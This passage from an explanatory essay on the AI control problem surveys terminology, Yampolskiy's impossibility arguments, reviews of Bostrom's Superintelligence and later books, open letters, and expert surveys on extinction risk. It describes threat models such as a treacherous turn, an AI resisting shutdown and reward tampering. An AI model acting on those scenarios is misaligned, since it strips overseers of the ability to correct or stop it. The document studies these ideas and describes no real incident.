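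The newer term, "alignment", also sounded friendlier. *AI alignment*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, compares aligning an AI to pointing a rocket in the right direction and says that "control problem" can sound adversarial. "AI control" has since returned as the name of a research programme on using AI systems safely even if they are not aligned.

Human control of weapons is a separate subject from the control problem. Campaigners and diplomats who call for "meaningful human control" want a person, not the weapon, to decide when to use force and to answer for the result. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands it. A simple drone can fail both conditions,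 so a parliamentary debate about human control of weapons is not evidence that legislators have considered superintelligence, even if the speakers use similar words.

The control problem is the task of preventing loss of control, the outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The system need not be superintelligent. Russell mentions the world's poor record of containing malware as a reason to doubt that governments could enforce rules on AI. The term "loss of control" also doesn't specify who has lost control. The lawyer Matthew Scherer distinguishes loss of control by those legally responsible for a system from loss of control by everyone.

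Officials can use the term "loss of control" without taking a position on what goals machines will have or how intelligent they will become, which may be part of its appeal in policy. It also covers cases that might turn out well, such as a benevolent machine that nobody could switch off.

### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can solve the control problem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he pointed out that nobody had proved that people could control a superintelligence, and collected arguments that they could never control one fully.

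One of his examples is a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops as soon as it can do so safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that they need exercise. With each version, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger has less say.

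Yampolskiy's shortest argument is a paradox. If someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to "Disobey!", nothing it does will count as following the order. This rules out a machine that can carry out every order anyone could phrase, but control does not require such a machine. People control lifts, for example, even though they cannot make a lift go up and down at the same time.

The car example is a better argument because it shows a real conflict between obedience and good results, much like the one Milli and her colleagues found. People may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. To show that the control problem has no solution, Yampolskiy would also have to show that every such compromise leaves too great a risk of catastrophe. His case for that relies heavily on the lack of any proof that control is possible. The lack of a proof is a good reason to ask developers for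 evidence before they build a superintelligence, but it does not establish that control is impossible.

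## How reviewers and journalists summarised the books

Most of the arguments described so far first appeared in papers, talks and blog posts that few people outside the field read. Five books brought them to a wider public.

| Book | Author | Published | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat, a documentary film-maker | October 2013 | The race to build advanced AI could end the human era |
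| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | July 2014 in Britain, September 2014 in the United States | Existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of machine superintelligence |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | August 2017 | Advanced AI could lead to very different futures, and people should discuss which they want |
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | October 2019 | Machines should serve human preferences while staying uncertain what those are |
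| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | September 2025 | A superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone |

*Superintelligence* was probably the most influential of these. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits it, more than any other book, with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Khatchadourian (2015) called it a "dense meditation" in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, but it sold surprisingly well, ranking 17th on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014. *Life 3.0* and the 2025 book were also Times best-sellers.

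Bostrom had not written for a mass audience. In *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, a review for the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, Thorn (2015) said that Bostrom wrote for an earlier version of himself. Thorn thought the book suited people with some training in philosophy and planned to teach a course from it, at a chapter a week. Wilson (2017), reviewing the book for the journal *Information Research*, suggested that casual readers might do better to read a few reviews that summarised its arguments. Many people presumably did that and knew the arguments only through reviews.

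### The claim and its conditions

In his eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argues that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. His argument has three steps, and he hedges each one. The first superintelligence *may* gain enough of a lead to shape the future alone, it *could easily* have final goals unlike human ones, and it would *likely* have reasons to acquire resources without limit, including the ones that people need to live.

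The words "plausible" and "default" also qualify the conclusion. "Plausible" is weaker than "probable", and "default" means what happens if nobody prevents it. Several later chapters are about how to prevent it.

These hedges substantially lower the implied risk. Suppose that each of the three steps has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. All three then hold about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the machine's makers also have an even chance of solving the control problem, the risk of catastrophe is about 26%. Bostrom gave no such figures, but with them, a summary that changes every "may" to "will" raises the implied risk to 50%, and one that also leaves out the control problem implies that catastrophe is certain.

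*Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a blog post of long extracts, includes the preface, where Bostrom wrote that he had placed each qualifier, such as "possibly" or "might", deliberately and that many of his points were "probably wrong". He still thought they were better than the usual view that people could ignore superintelligence for the time being.

### What the summaries kept

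In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) laid out the book's argument as a formal map of premises and conclusions. He kept nearly all of it, including the qualifiers "plausible" and "default", and added that the intelligence explosion is itself only "a serious possibility". However, he narrowed Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" to the extinction of human civilisation.

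Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he wrote that one AI project "might" pull far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide, and noted that Bostrom's claims about goals come with caveats. He also kept the condition about control, writing that the risk arises if people do not manage the technology properly. But he summarised the central claim as the default outcome "is likely to be catastrophic", which is stronger than Bostrom's "plausible".

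Thorn erred slightly in the other direction. He wrote that a superintelligence "could" act in a way that ends humanity "despite the absence of malevolence", which is accurate about motives but omits the idea that this happens by default. On another point he made Bostrom sound firmer, describing him as confident that human-level AI is inevitable unless a global catastrophe intervenes. In a passage that Brundage quotes, Bostrom says only that it has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. Bostrom could be sure that it will arrive and unsure when, but a reader of Thorn's sentence alone would expect a more dogmatic book.

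Newspaper verdicts on Bostrom's book in 2014 were mostly cautious. The science editor of the *Financial Times* thought the risk was large enough that society should start considering how to give future machines good values. The *Guardian*'s reviewer pointed out that existing machines were intelligent in only a limited sense, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence. Verdicts like these help people judge how seriously to take Bostrom, but they don't explain why a machine would do harm, which most needs explaining.

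Ronald Bailey tried to explain Bostrom's argument in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He wrote that if people fail to meet the challenge, "malevolent or indifferent" AI "will likely destroy us all". Bailey kept the condition that people fail to control the AI, but he dropped the need for a decisive lead over rivals, changed "plausible" to "likely", and added malevolence. He also wrote that the intelligence explosion could take "days, hours, or even seconds", whereas Bostrom thought anything from minutes to years was likely and did not rule out decades.

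Quillette summarised Bostrom's book in fourteen numbered points and stated several of them more strongly than he did. In its outline, the intelligence explosion "will be rapid", the first superintelligence "will attain" a decisive advantage, and doom is "(very likely)" the default. Quillette kept a "may" in the point about goals, where the machine's goals may be "orthogonal to" human ones, but wrongly explained this as "at variance with" them. Bostrom used "orthogonal" to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, not that a machine's goals conflict with ours.

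The reviewer then objected that "a lot has to go consistently and infallibly wrong" for catastrophe to follow. This is a good objection to the outline, which presents most of the steps as things that "will" happen. It is a weaker objection to the book, which presents each step as only plausible and so already implies that the sequence would fail fairly often.

Quillette's summary ends with the point that a collaborative approach, willing to "decelerate", is best. Betz found arguments in the book both for and against slowing down. One argument for starting early is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts sooner has less existing technology to build on, so it would take longer to succeed and give people more time to prepare. Bostrom discussed this argument alongside others for slowing down, which a one-line policy conclusion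 cannot convey.

### Wilks's lecture

Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher who worked on language, departed furthest from the text. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) quoted Bostrom's description of a machine that cooperates while it is weak and "strikes" once it is strong enough. He called this Bostrom's "core prediction", but the book uses it to define a treacherous turn, one way a project could fail.

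Wilks also said that Bostrom "argues strongly" that there will be only one superintelligence, and asked why several could not cooperate. Bostrom thought a single one fairly likely, but his eleventh chapter is about a world in which several exist and none dominates. Wilks complained that Bostrom does not define "existential catastrophe". He may be strictly right about the phrase, but Bostrom defines existential risk in the same chapter, and the meaning follows from that.

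Wilks mainly objected that Bostrom never explained why a machine's values should be hostile to people. He observed that most religions worship humanity's creator, so a superintelligence might feel something similar about us. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require hostile values. Wilks left out instrumental convergence, so the machine in his version seems to attack for no reason.

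Wilks's criticism of the book's treatment of the technology was stronger than his earlier points. Bostrom's account of AI centres on reasoning and explicit goals, and Wilks pointed out that the field had moved to machine learning on large amounts of data, which the book barely discusses.

*Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarised Bostrom's conclusion accurately in one sentence: "We better be damn careful what kind of intelligent machines we build." The summary leaves out his argument, but it does not add claims that the machines would be malicious, that they will arrive by a particular date or that disaster is certain.

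### Brundage's complaint and his criticisms

Brundage complained that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". He meant opinion pieces that claimed to debunk their worry by listing things AI could not yet do. Bostrom had argued that highly intelligent machines might be decades away or more, and that keeping them safe was hard enough to justify research now. The limits of AI in 2015 do not refute that argument. A critic would have to show that the problem is easy, or that people will have plenty of time to solve it once the machines are close.

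The same reply appeared nine years later, when Quillette called ChatGPT "a zombie librarian" that was extremely useful but posed no existential risk. Bostrom had never suggested that a system like the ChatGPT of 2024 would pose such a risk.

Brundage admired the book but did not think it had settled whether one project could race ahead of the world. He cited three doubters:

- Robin Hanson thought that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental tools. If so, there is no single place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to outpace everyone else.
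- Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. A machine that added its own effort to AI research might then speed it up less than Bostrom supposed.
- Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that research might hit a wall because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially. Computers might end up about as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge.

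All of these objections concern the first of Bostrom's three steps, the decisive lead. If they are right, the argument about goals can still be sound, but no single machine would be able to impose its goals on everyone.

The advice in the final chapters also disappointed Brundage. Bostrom proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or how. Bostrom also urged AI projects to collaborate without explaining how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage considered Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity a modest starting point, since people had long called for values to guide the design of technology. AI already affected billions of people, and Brundage thought governing it more democratically might matter whether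 or not superintelligence ever arrived.

Thorn made the less common criticism that Bostrom had understated the difficulty of one part of the problem. Bostrom argued that a machine's initial beliefs need not be exactly right, because machines that start from somewhat different beliefs will end up agreeing if they get enough evidence. Thorn replied that the machine also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. A machine with good goals but a bad rule could be badly deluded about the world and still do great harm.

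### Malice, dates and certainty

Three distortions recur in the coverage. The most common is attributing malice to the machines, which even careful writers did. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, described an "innocent" machine that turns the planet into paperclip factories, but also asked whether "a single malevolent one" would emerge. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, recommended the book as support for readers' "fears of Skynet", the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. *Nature* headed its review of Russell's book "Raging robots, hapless humans", although Russell's argument does not depend on machines feeling rage.

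Describing the danger as malice invites the mistaken rebuttal that machines pose no danger because they cannot feel. The Quillette reviewer spent several paragraphs arguing that machines probably cannot feel, then conceded that Bostrom "does not need hatred or feelings" for his argument.

Bostrom is only slightly to blame here. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that he had complained that people picture such machines as very clever maths nerds with human motives. His paperclip example was meant to counter this habit. But he also used the words "treacherous" and "malignant", and wrote of a machine that strikes "without warning or provocation". A hurried reader could easily take this language to imply malice.

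The second distortion is a fixed date, as in Noema's headline *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Bostrom reported surveys in which experts gave dates, but he put little trust in them and wrote near the end of the book that the intelligence explosion "might still be many decades off". Shortly before that, in the book's most famous image, he compared people facing superintelligence to small children playing with a bomb who can hear "a faint ticking sound". Khatchadourian quoted the bomb and the ticking near the start of his profile without the sentence about decades, and in 2016 the *Observer* used the bomb as a headline. A ticking bomb suggests a countdown, so Bostrom partly invited this misreading too.

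Bostrom rarely made near-term forecasts in *Superintelligence*, and the one he made about Go was too slow. He wrote that if Go programs kept improving at the same rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years after the book came out.

Press coverage made Bostrom's claims sound more certain than they were, a distortion he did more to invite than any other. *Slate* ran an extract under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", and headline writers generally left out qualifiers such as "plausible". They did the same to Tegmark, who had sketched a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant; the *Guardian*'s headline was "we are ignoring the AI apocalypse". But Bostrom himself came close to certainty in his last pages, where he wrote that the chances of everyone having the sense to put the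 bomb down "seem almost negligible", and that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". Khatchadourian noticed "moments of messianic urgency" in an otherwise analytical book, and sensed an argument that Bostrom was perhaps afraid to make openly.

The book also separates its warnings from the conditions attached to them. The conditions are in the middle chapters, which are hard going, while the book opens with the fable about sparrows who adopt an owl and closes with the bomb comparison. Koch warmly recommended "the opening and the closing chapters". Anyone who read only those would have met the most alarming passages and missed much of the reasoning that limits them. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." That is honest, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which claims to soften.

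### A book that did argue for near-certainty

Reviewers had much less room to exaggerate the claims of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat the outcome in their title as close to certain. A reviewer who called that outcome "very likely" would have understated their view.

Some coverage still left out the condition in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *New Scientist* headed its review "No, AI isn't going to kill us all", but Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted that it would. They want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was settled. The *Guardian*'s reviewer kept the condition and called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow".

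Because the thesis was so plain, critics could focus on whether it was true. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book hardly defends a sudden intelligence explosion, although she thought its claim that people get only one try depends on it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the claim holds even if machines improve gradually, because there will still be a first one able to overpower everyone, and its makers cannot learn from a failure that kills them. Harms is right that there must be a first such machine if progress continues, but slower progress would give people more chances to learn from weaker machines beforehand, so speed still affects how likely that one try is to fail.

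Yudkowsky and Soares stated their claim bluntly, so they avoided most of the misreadings that Bostrom suffered, but their claim was also easier to reject. A reader who finishes their book believing that the risk is 20% disagrees with them, but could still accept everything that Bostrom meant by "plausible".

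## Warnings, open letters and surveys of experts

Few people can judge for themselves whether an intelligence explosion is likely or whether a robot would resist being switched off, so most go by who believes in these risks. In early 2014, the believers were mainly philosophers, futurists and their donors. Over the next twelve years, supporters and critics argued about who was entitled to say that the risk was real.

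The Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* recalls that in 2007 the usual objection to worrying about AI risk was that only "random Internet crackpots" took it seriously. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, people objected instead that no real expert in the field was.

### A warning from four scientists

The physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published a short article in April 2014, about three months before *Superintelligence* came out. They started from the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. The *Independent* ran the piece on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014).

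The four listed the dangers in the order they expected them to arise, starting with autonomous weapons, followed by economic upheaval and then loss of control. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Newspaper readers therefore encountered the control problem before Bostrom's book made the term common.

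The four gave little argument for their warning. They pointed out that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, and they cited Good's intelligence explosion as a possibility. Both points concern what machines might be able to do, not why they would do harm. The four also compared the arrival of superintelligent machines to that of aliens. If aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just tell them to call when they got here. But the comparison assumes that the aliens are certain to come, and whether such machines would come was the point in dispute.

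Readers had to rely heavily on the reputations of the four writers, three of whom were physicists. Only Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, was an authority on AI. The four also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, one of which Tegmark had just helped to found. The warning reached a new audience, but it came partly from a network of people who already held the view. A blogger who quoted the article on 22 April titled the post *We should take Skynet seriously*, although the four had not predicted that AI would be malicious.

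### Musk, Gates and the letter of January 2015

In October 2014 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", an image that again suggested malice. Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, said on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not.

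Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers. They had not all reached their views separately either, so their warnings should probably count as fewer than three independent opinions. According to Scientific American, all three were responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. The link is clear for Hawking and Musk, who both sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, but less clear for Gates.

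The institute also drafted an open letter, which it circulated at a conference in Puerto Rico and made public on 12 January 2015. The four-paragraph letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that AI systems "do what we want them to do". More than 150 people signed at first, and this time many of them worked on AI. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

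The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Those who wanted to find them had to open the twelve-page list of research priorities that came with it. The list divided the work into four parts:

- Verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can they protect it from attack and manipulation?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?

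Near the end, the list quoted Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, on the possibility that people would "one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences. It also described existing techniques as inadequate for the control problem.

Tegmark succeeded in wording the open letter so that both worried and unworried researchers could accept it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed although he thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field's reputation. The signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers supported work on safety, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

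### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which became the sceptics' best-known line. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports that he thought the future too uncertain for anyone to consider such concerns usefully, and that he preferred to work on immediate, well-defined problems.

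They also quote a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make machines more capable. According to the reply, a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that the problem will never come up, but a weaker one to Ng's other point, that early research may be wasted if the technology turns out differently. The record there is mixed. Many early writers wrongly assumed that developers would type in goals, but Omohundro's worry about a machine that tampers with its own score still applies.

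Ng's joke also assumed that anyone who worried must expect the machines soon. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already rejected that assumption. It predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected, but argued that research should begin anyway because it would probably take several decades.

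### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Researchers polled one another about the risks of AI long before anyone founded an institute to study them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Among those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover", about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

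In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups a short questionnaire about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such a machine existing. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

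| Group | Asked | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |
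| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies (115 of 170) came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The groups gave dates within ten years of one another, but the conference-goers put the chance of catastrophe two to four times as high as the other two groups did. The overall figure of 18% therefore depends on the mix of respondents.

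Refusals may also have distorted the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, would not answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To find out what people like him thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who had not replied, and three answered. Those three did not give especially late dates for the machines' arrival, but they were too few to represent the 379 who had not responded.

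The question about outcomes was also conditional on the machines existing. A researcher who thought such machines had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe if they did, would put the chance of both at 4%, which is still very high for the end of humanity.

Journalists had trouble interpreting these numbers. A headline from the security company Sophos, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), seems to have presented the average probability of 18% as a share of experts. If a hundred experts each saw an 18% chance of catastrophe, the average would be 18%, yet every one of them would think catastrophe was unlikely.

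### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Bostrom had used the survey in his book, and Etzioni responded with a survey of his own. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, one aim of the Allen Institute from its start in 2014 was to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity. Both sides therefore had a position to defend when they surveyed experts.

In March 2016 the AAAI sent Etzioni's poll to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. It contained a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

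- In the next 10 years: none
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- Never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and the press repeated this. Nature World News (2016) reported that more than 60% of respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

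Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell objected to the inference. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), they pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had treated a late date as a lack of concern. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni counted him among the experts who saw no danger. Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

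They added that the two surveys were consistent. Twenty-five years after Etzioni's poll would be 2041, and the most cited researchers in the earlier survey had given a median date of 2050 for an even chance of merely human-level machines. Anyone with that view would have picked "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the surveys put too little weight on late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a danger can be both distant and serious, as in their example of climate change. They were less careful with Müller and Bostrom's survey data. They wrote that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Etzioni had a better sample, with a higher response rate from fellows of the field's main American society, though Müller and Bostrom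 asked a better question.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, though a White House report on AI had partly eased this worry. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses no danger if it is far off. Still, he had thought Bostrom's idea worth putting to 193 of the field's senior members to refute it.

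### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Around the time of this dispute, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, downplayed the danger. This weakened the case for concern more than Ng's joke did, because deep learning was the technology that was advancing. Some researchers discounted Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI. Bengio soon came to regard the concern as valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems.

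Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom reported that Hinton doubted whether less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones, but did not expect machines smarter than humans for decades. His view later changed most on how soon they would arrive. In 2023 he left Google, and he has campaigned on the danger ever since. University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a $700,000 gift for this work from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grant-making. The gift came almost three years after he had spoken out, so it cannot explain why he did.

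LeCun has not followed them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how societies should weigh growth against extinction, lists well-known guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe. They range from 0% for LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and Paul Christiano and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. The numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and nobody derived them from data. Still, they show that experts who agree on how neural networks work can disagree completely about how dangerous they will become.

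LeCun argues that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution, so intelligent machines need not have it, but instrumental convergence does not depend on such a wish. He also holds that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach. This second argument has become harder to defend as systems built on language models have produced a lot of new mathematics. It could still hold for the abilities he stresses, which depend on understanding the physical world.

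### The extinction statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed, but the laboratories did not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

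The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge". A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet while colleagues seem to find the idea silly, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names ends this silence because each researcher can see who else is worried and knows that the others can see it too.

Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement openly named extinction as a risk, but it proposed no action and did not explain how AI might cause it. Someone who feared that AI would help people engineer diseases could sign it without believing anything about superintelligence or the control problem. After May 2023, critics could no longer say that no real experts were worried, but they could still say that most were not, a claim that surveys could test.

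### What ordinary researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. The first, in 2016, went to authors at two major machine-learning conferences, whereas Müller and Bostrom's survey had drawn heavily on futurist gatherings. Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of the 1,634 people asked replied. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years. When asked instead when machines could do every *occupation*, which should be much the same thing, they said 122 years.

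By October 2023 AI Impacts had extended the survey to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies. Roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most unsolicited requests for work, and suspected that such non-responses skew the results. They probably do, but the size of the effect is unknown.

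For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers. Field asked them how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements.

Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", and 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

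Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but his data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had each participant read one of four texts, including a passage by Russell and a news story that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's passage should have changed people's views more than the news story. He found no significant difference, although one short passage may be a weak test.

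His most quotable figure is that 77% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". In the same survey 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since an engineer can think a bridge is very unlikely to fall and still want someone to inspect it. The 77% is therefore not the share of respondents who expect disaster, just as Etzioni's 67.5% was not the share who expect none.

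Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A further 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That answer has probably become outdated faster than any other in the survey.

### The call for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

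This was a much stronger demand than the earlier ones, and it named both superintelligence and control. It also attracted different signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed alongside Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, researchers at the leading AI companies and seven former members of the US Congress. Most of the signatories know no more about AI than Hawking or Gates did in 2014. Their signatures show political support, which a ban would need, but add little evidence that the danger is real.

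The condition about consensus reverses the burden of proof. Sceptics in 2015 wanted experts to agree that the risk was real before anyone acted on it, whereas under the statement experts would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it. Well-informed guesses of the risk range from 0% to almost 100%, so neither kind of agreement is close, and anyone who accepts the condition should expect a long ban.

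A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), quotes public polling that was circulating with the statement. Only 5% of those polled supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The 5% figure is more informative than the 64%, because people easily agree that something should be safe first. It suggests that hardly anyone outside the industry wanted the course the industry was on.

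### The Hinton Lectures of November 2026

Christiano gave the November 2026 lecture in an annual Toronto series named after Hinton. He helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, led alignment research at OpenAI, and in September 2026 joined the board of the non-profit that oversees the company. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The warnings in 2014, by contrast, came from people who did not build AI.

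At the lectures, Hinton put the orthogonality thesis in everyday words. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he called "being intelligent and wanting what we want" two very different things. He admitted that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people.

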